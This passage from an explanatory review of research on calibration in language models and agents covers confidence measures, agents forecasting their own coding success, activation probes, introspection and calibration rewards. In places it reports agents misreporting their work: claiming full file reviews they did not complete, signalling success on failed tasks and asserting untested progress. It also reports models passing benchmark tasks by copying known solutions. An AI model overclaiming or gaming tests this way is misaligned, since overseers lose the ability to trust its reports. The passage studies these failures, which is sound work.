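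Reading confidence from token probabilities can give a different result. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that, on 2,487 medical exam questions, models stated high confidence whether they were right or wrong, but their token probabilities were more often above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. Their models wrote out reasoning before answering, and once the reasoning has named an answer, a model will give a high probability to repeating it, even if the reasoning is wrong.

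Another source of disagreement is that a human sample contains many different people, while a model's sample consists of repeated runs of one system. On the trivia questions, people's average estimate before the task was only 0.4 questions below their average score, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. The typical person was still wrong by 3.5 questions. ChatGPT-4o's average estimate was 3.3 questions too high, and its typical error was 3.4, because it made nearly the same mistake every time. People were therefore far better calibrated than ChatGPT-4o by the group average, but almost no different by the typical error. Sun and colleagues used group averages, so a typical participant in their study may have been off by more than the 4-point overconfidence they found for the human sample.

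Finally, the result depends on which models a study includes. Reasoning models had a large advantage over chat models on LifeEval, but only a small one on BoolQ (an average ECE of 0.10 versus 0.12), and the two groups were almost equal on SciQ. The categories are also uncertain. Michael and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, though Ghosh and Panday ran it with extended reasoning. Gemini got 97% of the LSAT-AR puzzles right, while two Claude models in the reasoning group got fewer than half. On the same puzzles, OpenAI's o3 was underconfident by 15 points and OpenAI's GPT-4o was overconfident by 50.

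## Tests of whether agents can predict their own success

When a language model states its confidence in a date or a sum, the answer already exists, but an agent may forecast its success at a whole task, such as repairing a piece of software, before starting the work. Only the final result shows whether the forecast was right.

In a long task, a small error in an agent's estimate of its success rate per step can become a large error in its estimate for the whole task. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the repair 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. If it estimates its rate per step at 98%, it will predict a 67% chance of completing the repair, so a 3-point error in the rate per step becomes a 31-point error for the task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) found that lengthening one kind of task cut the success rate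 of GPT-5 variants from 93% to 7%.

Agents often have better odds in real work than in this example, because they can notice a mistake or try another route. If three independent routes each work 30% of the time, an agent that can tell when one has failed and try the next succeeds about 66% of the time. A good forecast therefore has to account for recoveries as well as mistakes.

An agent's forecasts may change as it works, but if they are calibrated, their average stays the same. If an agent succeeds on 35 of 100 tasks, calibrated forecasts average 35% before the start, halfway through and at the end, with rises on some tasks offsetting falls on others. Discrimination should improve, since later forecasts can draw on more evidence.

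### One hundred coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts for 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The tasks require editing an average of 107 lines across four files, and a task counts as solved if the edited code passes hidden tests. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22.

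Separate runs of the same models estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the forecaster could read the task and the project's files but couldn't run code. During the attempt, it read the record so far. Afterwards, one reviewer examined the finished patch (the proposed code change), and another examined the same patch with instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table gives the average forecast, followed by the AUROC.

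| Time of the forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After the work | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |
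| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The ordinary reviewers overestimated success by 34 to 55 percentage points. They gave nearly three quarters of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success. The reviewer of GPT-5.2-Codex patches had a Brier score of 0.40, worse than the 0.23 it would have had by giving every patch 35%, the true success rate. The other two models' reviewers also did worse than this kind of constant forecast.

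All three models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success slightly better before the work than after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch reassures the reviewer, while a forecaster with no patch to look at has to consider what makes the task difficult. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster gave the agent a 45% chance of success because it would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer gave the finished patch, which failed, an 82% chance.

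This pattern is only suggestive. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The comparisons for the three models also use the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

### Cold feet and bug hunting

Average forecasts fell by 20 to 41 points between the first quarter of the work and the third. Calibrated forecasts would have kept the same average, so the fall is a sign of miscalibration. It also did little to help predict the result, because the average forecasts for attempts that would succeed and attempts that would fail stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's forecasts fell slightly further for successes (46 points) than for failures (38 points). Gemini may be an exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it had only 22 successes,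 so the rise could be due to chance.

Claude's average forecast rose from 17% to 61% when the reviewer saw the finished patch instead of the unfinished work. The forecasts seem to have depended more on the kind of material reviewed than on whether the code worked.

Instructions to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one task, the agent added a single line so that search results would include a missing identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail. Bug hunting cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for ordinary review.

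For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, bug hunting lowered the average forecast by 11 points for patches that passed and 12 for patches that failed. A uniform drop like this improves calibration but not discrimination, and someone who knew the model's past success rate could make the same correction without running a second review. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a simple recalibration, to the ordinary reviewer's forecasts, the ECE fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug hunting. The paper doesn't state whether they fitted the recalibration to the same tasks they tested it on. If they did, 0.01 is too favorable.

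The search may have helped the other two models distinguish failures from successes. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

### How far faulty tests could narrow the gap

Sampling error can't explain the overconfidence, because a success rate of 35% on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 9 points. Faulty grading is a more serious objection. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Investigator agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% broken, and experienced software engineers judged 34.1% broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

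Broken tasks can fail correct solutions or pass incorrect ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 tasks, includes an example of each. One task concerns an operator that checks whether a value is absent from a list. The test expects "false" where the right answer is "true", so a correct solution fails. Another task requires a way to register without an email address, but its tests supply one, so they never check that requirement. Lenient tests were the most common fault in that audit. In OpenAI's audit, tests that checked too little affected between 4.1% and 9.4% of the benchmark.

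To see how much faulty grading could matter, suppose 30 of the 100 sampled tasks were broken and every model failed all 30.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's average forecast | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Success rate as graded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Success rate on the 70 sound tasks | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| Success rate if all 30 failures were correct work | 65% | 52% | 57% |

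If the reviewers' forecasts averaged about the same on the sound tasks, gaps of 23, 46 and 22 points remain. Counting all 30 failures as correct work reduces the gaps to 8, 25 and 4 points. Also using the engineers' figure of 34.1% broken tasks eliminates Claude's gap. But this would require GPT-5.2-Codex to have done every broken task correctly while solving only half of the sound ones.

Even the calculation based on sound tasks is generous to the reviewers, since the models probably passed some of the broken tasks. According to OpenAI, frontier models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At most 73% of those tasks are sound, so models must have passed at least a quarter of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark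 because some models passed tasks by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

Grading errors could therefore plausibly explain up to about 40% of the gap for GPT-5.2-Codex, a third for Claude and a sixth for Gemini. They hardly affect the finding about discrimination. If 15 of GPT-5.2-Codex's 65 graded failures were really correct, and looked to the reviewer like other correct patches, the true AUROC would be about 0.60 instead of the measured 0.58.

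The reviewers who made the forecasts had not done the work themselves, so the experiment tested whether a model can judge another run of itself. They don't seem to have favored their own model's work. In a check on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% against 72% for its own.

### Forecasts by the agent doing the work

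In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models attempt 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 70 tool calls (commands to run, read or edit something) per repair. After every call, the agent itself estimated the chance that it would eventually succeed. All ten models were overconfident, so the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found doesn't depend on using a separate reviewer.

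However, all the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, while the observers of Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. The models and tasks also differed, so it is unclear whether doing the work caused the rise. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on repairs they would complete, which at first improved their discrimination. Their confidence on repairs they would fail then rose slowly, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting an answer than after their first tool call, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

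OpenAI later stopped using this benchmark as well. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites increasing contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions appeared in models' training data. Contamination would raise the success rate, so it is not an obvious source of overconfidence.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether agents would turn down work they were likely to fail. They offered each model a series of nine contracts for short Python tasks, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result if it accepted. Accepting everything and declining everything both earn zero on average. A perfect forecaster would accept only the tasks it could solve and earn an average of 50 cents per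 contract offered.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from accepting most contracts to accepting about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made about zero profit. Every model kept forecasting success rates above 50%, even after failing half of its earlier attempts.

For most of the models that made more money, discrimination improved only slightly. They earned more because they accepted fewer contracts, which made use of the discrimination they already had. Suppose an agent can solve half the tasks it is offered. It forecasts a 90% chance of success on six in ten of the tasks it can solve and four in ten of those it can't, and 70% on the rest. If it accepts whenever its forecast exceeds 50%, it takes every contract and earns nothing. If it accepts only when its forecast exceeds 80%, it succeeds on 30% of all contracts offered and fails on 20%, for an average profit of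 10 cents per offer. Its forecasts and its AUROC of 0.60 are the same in both cases.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were consistent with maximizing expected utility, given their stated chances of success. Kalai and colleagues' abstention tests had left open whether models answer too often because they are overconfident or because they fail to apply a threshold. In Barkan and colleagues' tests, overconfidence was the main problem. The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, though, because the researchers estimated each model's attitude to risk from its own decisions. When a model's acceptances fall much more than its forecasts, the model may be averse to risk, or its stated forecasts may have lagged behind the estimates that guided its decisions.

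The contract experiment also had reasoning switched off, because a reasoning model could solve a short task before forecasting whether it would succeed. In a simpler experiment on 1,140 such tasks, all the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models made better forecasts, while the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

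### When the outcome is still open

Agents that search for information may predict their own success much better once they have finished than while they are still working. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models difficult research questions and tools for searching and reading the web. The agents stated their confidence after every step. At the end, the AUROC of their stated confidence averaged 0.85 across three sets of questions. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any other measure of uncertainty averaged above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even when the agents were 90% of the way through.

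Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another, so its early confidence describes a search it no longer pursues. In one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% while it searched using only some of these clues. After it combined them and found Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, its confidence rose to 95%.

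On BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web browsing, 87% of attempts contained at least one detected switch, and the average was 8.5. In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. The same pattern appeared among questions of similar difficulty.

Early in a task, an agent may have little evidence about whether it will succeed, for example if success depends on a search it hasn't thought of yet. Difficulty telling which attempts will succeed at that stage therefore isn't necessarily a failure of self-knowledge. This lack of evidence doesn't explain overconfidence, because an agent that can't tell its attempts apart could still state its usual success rate.

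The contrast with Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers may come from the tasks. An agent searching for a person can see when someone fits every clue, and if it has found no one, it knows that it is guessing. A patch can look complete and still fail in a case the reviewer didn't consider. Li and colleagues also asked the agent that had done the work rather than a separate reviewer, so comparing the two studies can't show which difference matters more. In Li and colleagues' intervention tests, starting again after a low final confidence worked better than intervening midway.

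### Training on the final outcome

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to better predict their own success. The agent stated a confidence c with every action and received a score of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. As with the Brier score, the agent does best on average by stating its true chance of success. Earlier methods scored confidence by whether the current answer or step was correct, which is less informative for a task with many possible routes.

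The agents used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in text-based environments, including ALFWorld, which consists of household chores. In the live ALFWorld training, the agent attempted each task six times, so each attempt could be compared with the other five.

An ordinary AUROC compares any step from a successful attempt with any step from a failed one. The successful step may have higher confidence because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because few steps have elapsed. The number of elapsed steps alone can produce a high AUROC. If successful attempts end after 10 steps and failed ones run to a limit of 50, a rule that lowers confidence at every step, whatever has happened, has an AUROC of 0.90.

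Hathidara separated these explanations by comparing different sets of steps. Comparing average confidence between tasks shows whether the agent recognizes difficult tasks. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task controls for difficulty, and matching them by step number also controls for elapsed time. In another check, Hathidara used only the first few steps, where the step number is almost no help in predicting success.

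On recorded attempts in three environments, training raised the unadjusted AUROC of the agents' confidence from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86, higher than the trained agents' confidence in two of the three environments. After statistical adjustment for both factors, the trained agents still scored 0.63–0.81, while the untrained ones were close to chance.

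In live training on ALFWorld, the AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. At the first step, before the agent had received any feedback, it rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent became better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The AUROC for telling attempts apart was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, and no version met the success criterion Hathidara had set in advance. These comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a modest gain. In TextWorld, another text-based environment, the corresponding AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps.

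Calibration improved sharply on ALFWorld, with the ECE falling from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent succeeded in about 20% of attempts, but failed attempts last longer and so contribute more steps. Training barely changed the success rate.

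Kaddour and colleagues graded one attempt per task for each model, so the models' modest ability to tell successes from failures may reflect only a sense of which tasks are hard. Recognizing a hopeless task is enough to decide what to hand to a person at the start, but deciding whether to abandon an attempt and try again requires judging the attempt itself.

### Long research runs and newer models

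In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) observed agents that worked for up to a day. Each agent received the data, code and existing methods from a published machine-learning paper, but not the paper's own solution, and tried to improve on those methods. An agent built on GPT-5 improved on them in only one of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the published solution.

The transcripts contain many optimistic forecasts. In a project on training simulated robots, an agent predicted that "Returns should improve substantially" when its rewards were near zero. Later it described its system as in a "strong state" with an average reward of about 17, compared with 3,395 for an existing method. The agent made these statements after changing the code or launching a job, without having tested whether the change had helped.

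Agents also misread evidence about work in progress. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, checked a training log at least six times over eight hours. It noticed that the file had stopped changing but decided that the output was probably waiting in a buffer, when in fact the job had crashed. Another agent concluded from empty logs that three jobs had failed and canceled them after 52 minutes. Garikaparthi and colleagues note that agents watched surface signs, such as whether a process was running, instead of tracking progress. Their examples show how a forecast can go wrong during a long run, but the agents did not regularly give probabilities, so their calibration cannot be measured.

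Comparable forecasting tests of models released since mid-2026 are hard to find, and the older figures are a poor guide to these models because pass rates on SWE-bench Pro have risen. A model that now passes 80% of the tasks and still forecasts a 75% success rate would look slightly underconfident, even if it had become no better at predicting which of its patches fail.

The nearest evidence concerns what newer agents report about finished work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files that fit within each model's working memory. They counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents failed to touch every file in 68% of the 1,140 runs. They claimed a complete review in 53% of these incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27%.

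| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs that claimed a full review | Incomplete runs that did not mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |

Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. They could have avoided the false claims without any forecasting, because their context already contained a record of the files they had opened. Smyth and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities or try to establish intent, so the results can't show whether the agents had lost track of their work or knowingly misreported it.

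Records of an agent's actions may be a better guide to whether it succeeded than its closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that carried out tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly signaled completion claimed success in 76% of their failures. Often the agent had looked up information without changing anything. Language models acting as judges tended to treat long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of success. A simple classifier trained on the agents' command sequences detected the false claims on new tasks with an AUROC of 0.95.

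## Experiments on internal signals and on training for calibration

A language model may state 90% confidence in a wrong answer because nothing inside it distinguishes that answer from a right one, or because it has an internal sign of doubt that isn't reflected in the number it states. Fixing the first problem requires more knowledge or more computation, while the second may only require a different question or some further training.

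### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both calibration and accuracy, because the models were biased against choosing it.

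They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the best prediction was two thirds. On new trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86.

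The ability carried over unevenly to other subjects. After training only on trivia, the largest model could still tell which arithmetic problems it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score was a mediocre 0.19. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training lowered the Brier score to 0.04. On a story-completion task, the trivia-trained model's AUROC was only 0.61. The experiment shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but because Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model, it is weaker evidence that the model could already do this before the training.

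OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of human exams, so post-training had changed the model's confidence without much changing what it knew.

In some models, the miscalibration caused by post-training is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that their post-trained models looked badly calibrated until they raised the temperature to 2.5. This adjustment takes each option's probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one option has 97% and three others have 1% each, the favorite falls to 68%. The same temperature largely fixed calibration on three different tests, so post-training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme.

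In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, before and after post-training. The average ECE of the token probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.19 after post-training. Putting the questions in the chat format that users normally see raised it to 0.22.

However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite in the Qwen3 family, where the post-trained models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base models by all three methods tested. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models, and the ECE of the smaller one rose from 0.04 to 0.24. They counted the probabilities of all four options, including the ones the model did not choose, which may explain part of the disagreement. Post-training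 often harms calibration, but it doesn't seem to always do so.

### Reading confidence from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. To build one, a researcher asks the model thousands of questions with known answers, records the activations at one layer and one point in the text, and marks each answer right or wrong. A typical probe then computes

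probability of being right = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to the marked answers, and the model itself doesn't change. With activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (0.6, 0.4, −1) and b = 0.2, the sum w·h + b is 0.5 and the probe gives 62%. Real probes do the same arithmetic with thousands of activations.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to two reasoning models using 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each probe reads the activations after the model has finished reasoning and just before it answers. The table gives results for one of the models, Qwen3-14B, on new TriviaQA questions and on three other question sets not used to fit the probe.

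| Question set | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The comparison on TriviaQA is unfair because Xi and colleagues had fitted the probe to right and wrong answers from that set but had not adjusted the stated confidence. When they recalibrated the stated confidence on TriviaQA too, its ECE fell to 0.013, as low as the probe's. But the recalibration did not carry over to the other three sets, where the adjusted numbers still had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with about 0.06 for the probe. The probe was also better at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.91 on EntityQuestions against 0.81 for stated confidence. On factual questions, then, these models contain better information about their own accuracy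 than their stated confidence conveys.

The same gap appears in forecasting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a small model trained to forecast events. Its forecasts with a stated probability of 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true 44% of the time. A probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes outperformed stated confidence in all three domains it tested. The probes were usually better calibrated when applied to activations from after the model had written its solution than from before.

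All four sets in the table ask for short facts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Xi and colleagues' probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. A probe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) transferred much worse. Its ECE was 0.10 on the kind of question used to fit it and 0.38 on six other sets, where its AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance. It read the model's final layer, and Xi and colleagues found that transfer gets worse towards the output layers. It was also fitted on questions about supplied paragraphs and tested on trivia, science and mathematics, a bigger change than between two sets of factual questions.

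A model's stated confidence varies with the wording of the request, so the gap between stated confidence and a probe's estimate varies too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use a single wording. If a different wording would have produced more accurate stated confidence, the comparison with a probe exaggerates how much the model leaves out.

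### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can have a high AUROC just by recognizing which questions a model finds hard. Xi and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The AUROC fell to 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for the other model, no better than counting how often each answer came up. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. The probe is therefore more useful for deciding whether to trust the model on a question than for choosing among its answers.

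*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined a model's activations before it had committed to an answer. Across questions, the activations added little to predictions of correctness based on question difficulty, but they helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

Another simple explanation is that the probe picks up features of the text, such as long answers or unusual words. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested this with a classifier given only word frequencies and lengths. The classifier predicted whether a model would change its answer on a second attempt with an AUROC of 0.56, so these surface features held little of the information.

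A researcher can also measure confidence without a probe, by checking how often repeated answers agree. If seven of ten sampled answers mean the same thing, that answer gets 70% confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models that have only been pretrained are well calibrated in this sense, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. According to the paper's theory, agreement should be calibrated if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each possible meaning. A long chain of reasoning can break this condition because the model can't predict where the reasoning will lead. The paper found that post-training can also break the calibration.

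Measuring agreement across ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Agreement can also underestimate accuracy. In one of Xi and colleagues' comparisons, the probe's score was far higher than the answer's frequency for 13% of the questions. On those questions, frequency underestimated accuracy by 38 percentage points, while the probe's score was close to the actual accuracy.

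### Whether the model uses the signal

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it, because the classifier extracts it. Suppose a model often makes mistakes about Portuguese footballers. Its activations have to represent the topic for it to answer, so a probe fitted to its errors can learn to give low probabilities whenever that topic comes up, even though the model itself may not associate the topic with doubt. *Not One Belief* (2026) similarly warns that a probe can learn the task instead of revealing what the activations encode.

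There is direct evidence that a model's internal and stated confidence are separate. *Not One Belief* cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction in activation space that predicts accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the direction behind stated confidence. Moving activations along one of two perpendicular directions doesn't change their component along the other, so a model's correctness signal can fall while its stated confidence stays at 95%.

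To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behavior changes. *Not One Belief* describes experiments by Kumaran in which pushing Gemma models' activations along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the models abstained. This shows that stated confidence is linked to a state that affects what the model does, but it does not show the same for the correctness signal that a probe reads. Miao and Ungar used this kind of intervention, called activation steering, to bring stated confidence closer to the probe's estimate, but they created that link themselves rather than finding it in the model.

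The probe's reading can change even when the facts do not. *Not One Belief* reports that, in the conversations it studied, the reading in one Qwen model changed with the answer the model kept. A researcher who uses the probe to measure belief may partly be measuring which answer the model has settled on.

### Limited introspection

A model introspects only if its reports about itself depend on its own internal state, and not just on general knowledge of which questions are hard. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than it predicted the other's. The effect was small, so the models may have learned mostly to predict how hard questions are in general.

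In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept to a model during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It couldn't have inferred the concept from the conversation, since the concept appeared nowhere in the text. Lindsey stressed that the ability was unreliable. A skeptic can add that the injected pattern also makes the model more likely to write the related word, and that noticing a strong artificial disturbance is very different from judging how reliable an ordinary answer is.

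*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), however, reports a negative result, even though models are highly skilled with language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives examples of a model's reports not matching its knowledge. Asked which type of coal is brown and fibrous, the model correctly answered lignite. When the same question began with "Do you know the answer?", it answered that it didn't know. On another question, the model answered that it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Training the model to make the two kinds of response consistent corrected both mismatches.

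### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Kadavath and colleagues had noticed that models rate their own samples as more plausible, but this could be because a model's answers differ in content from other people's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept the answer the same and changed only its apparent source.

They tested each of the four options for every MMLU question in two versions. In one, the option appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had given it. In the other, it appeared in the user's message. They then used three measures of the model's confidence that the option was correct: the probability of the word "true", a stated percentage, and a scale of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence was when the option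 appeared as the model's own answer.

| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Scale of phrases | 26.8 | 22.2 |

We would expect the opposite if the models mainly tended to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

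Their remedy is to ask about the answer as if it came from someone else. After the model answers, the user or developer sends the question and answer together in a new request and asks how likely the answer is to be right. On MMLU, this lowered the ECE by an average of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 for the three measures. On mathematics problems, common misconceptions and questions without listed options, the average reductions were between 0.06 and 0.18. The method needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals.

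The comparison of identical answers has two limitations. Each model had to consider all four options, so most of the answers in the assistant's turn were not ones the model would have given. The request for a percentage also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", so the phrasing may explain part of the effect.

The test also favors any method that lowers confidence. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to be the user's. Lowering every number would therefore improve calibration without improving discrimination, and ECE and the Brier score can't show whether the remedy does more than that.

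### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward in reinforcement learning, which alters the model itself, whereas rewording a question does not. Ordinary training gives reasoning models a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence they state, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows.

In their method, the model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program compares the answer with the correct one and sets c to 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reward is

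c − (q − c)².

The training algorithm then makes responses with higher rewards more likely. The table shows the reward for two levels of confidence and the average reward for a model that is right 90% or 50% of the time.

| Stated confidence q | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average if right 90% of the time | Average if right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
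| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The model earns the highest average reward by stating its actual chance of being right, as with the Brier score alone. If that chance is p and the model states q = p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, earns 0.09 on average.

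Some proper scores would fail in this formula. Suppose the second term were the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with an honest 50% confidence would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination avoids this problem if the penalty for a confident error has a suitable upper limit.

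The reward doesn't teach a model to abstain. Since p² is never negative, even a guess that is very unlikely to be right is worth making if the model reports its confidence honestly. The user or another program has to decide what to do with an answer given with 10% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on mathematics and on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the useful paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so that the model often lacked the facts it needed. The table compares the original model with models trained the ordinary way and models trained with the calibration reward. The columns for other subjects are averages over six sets of questions for HotpotQA and five for mathematics.

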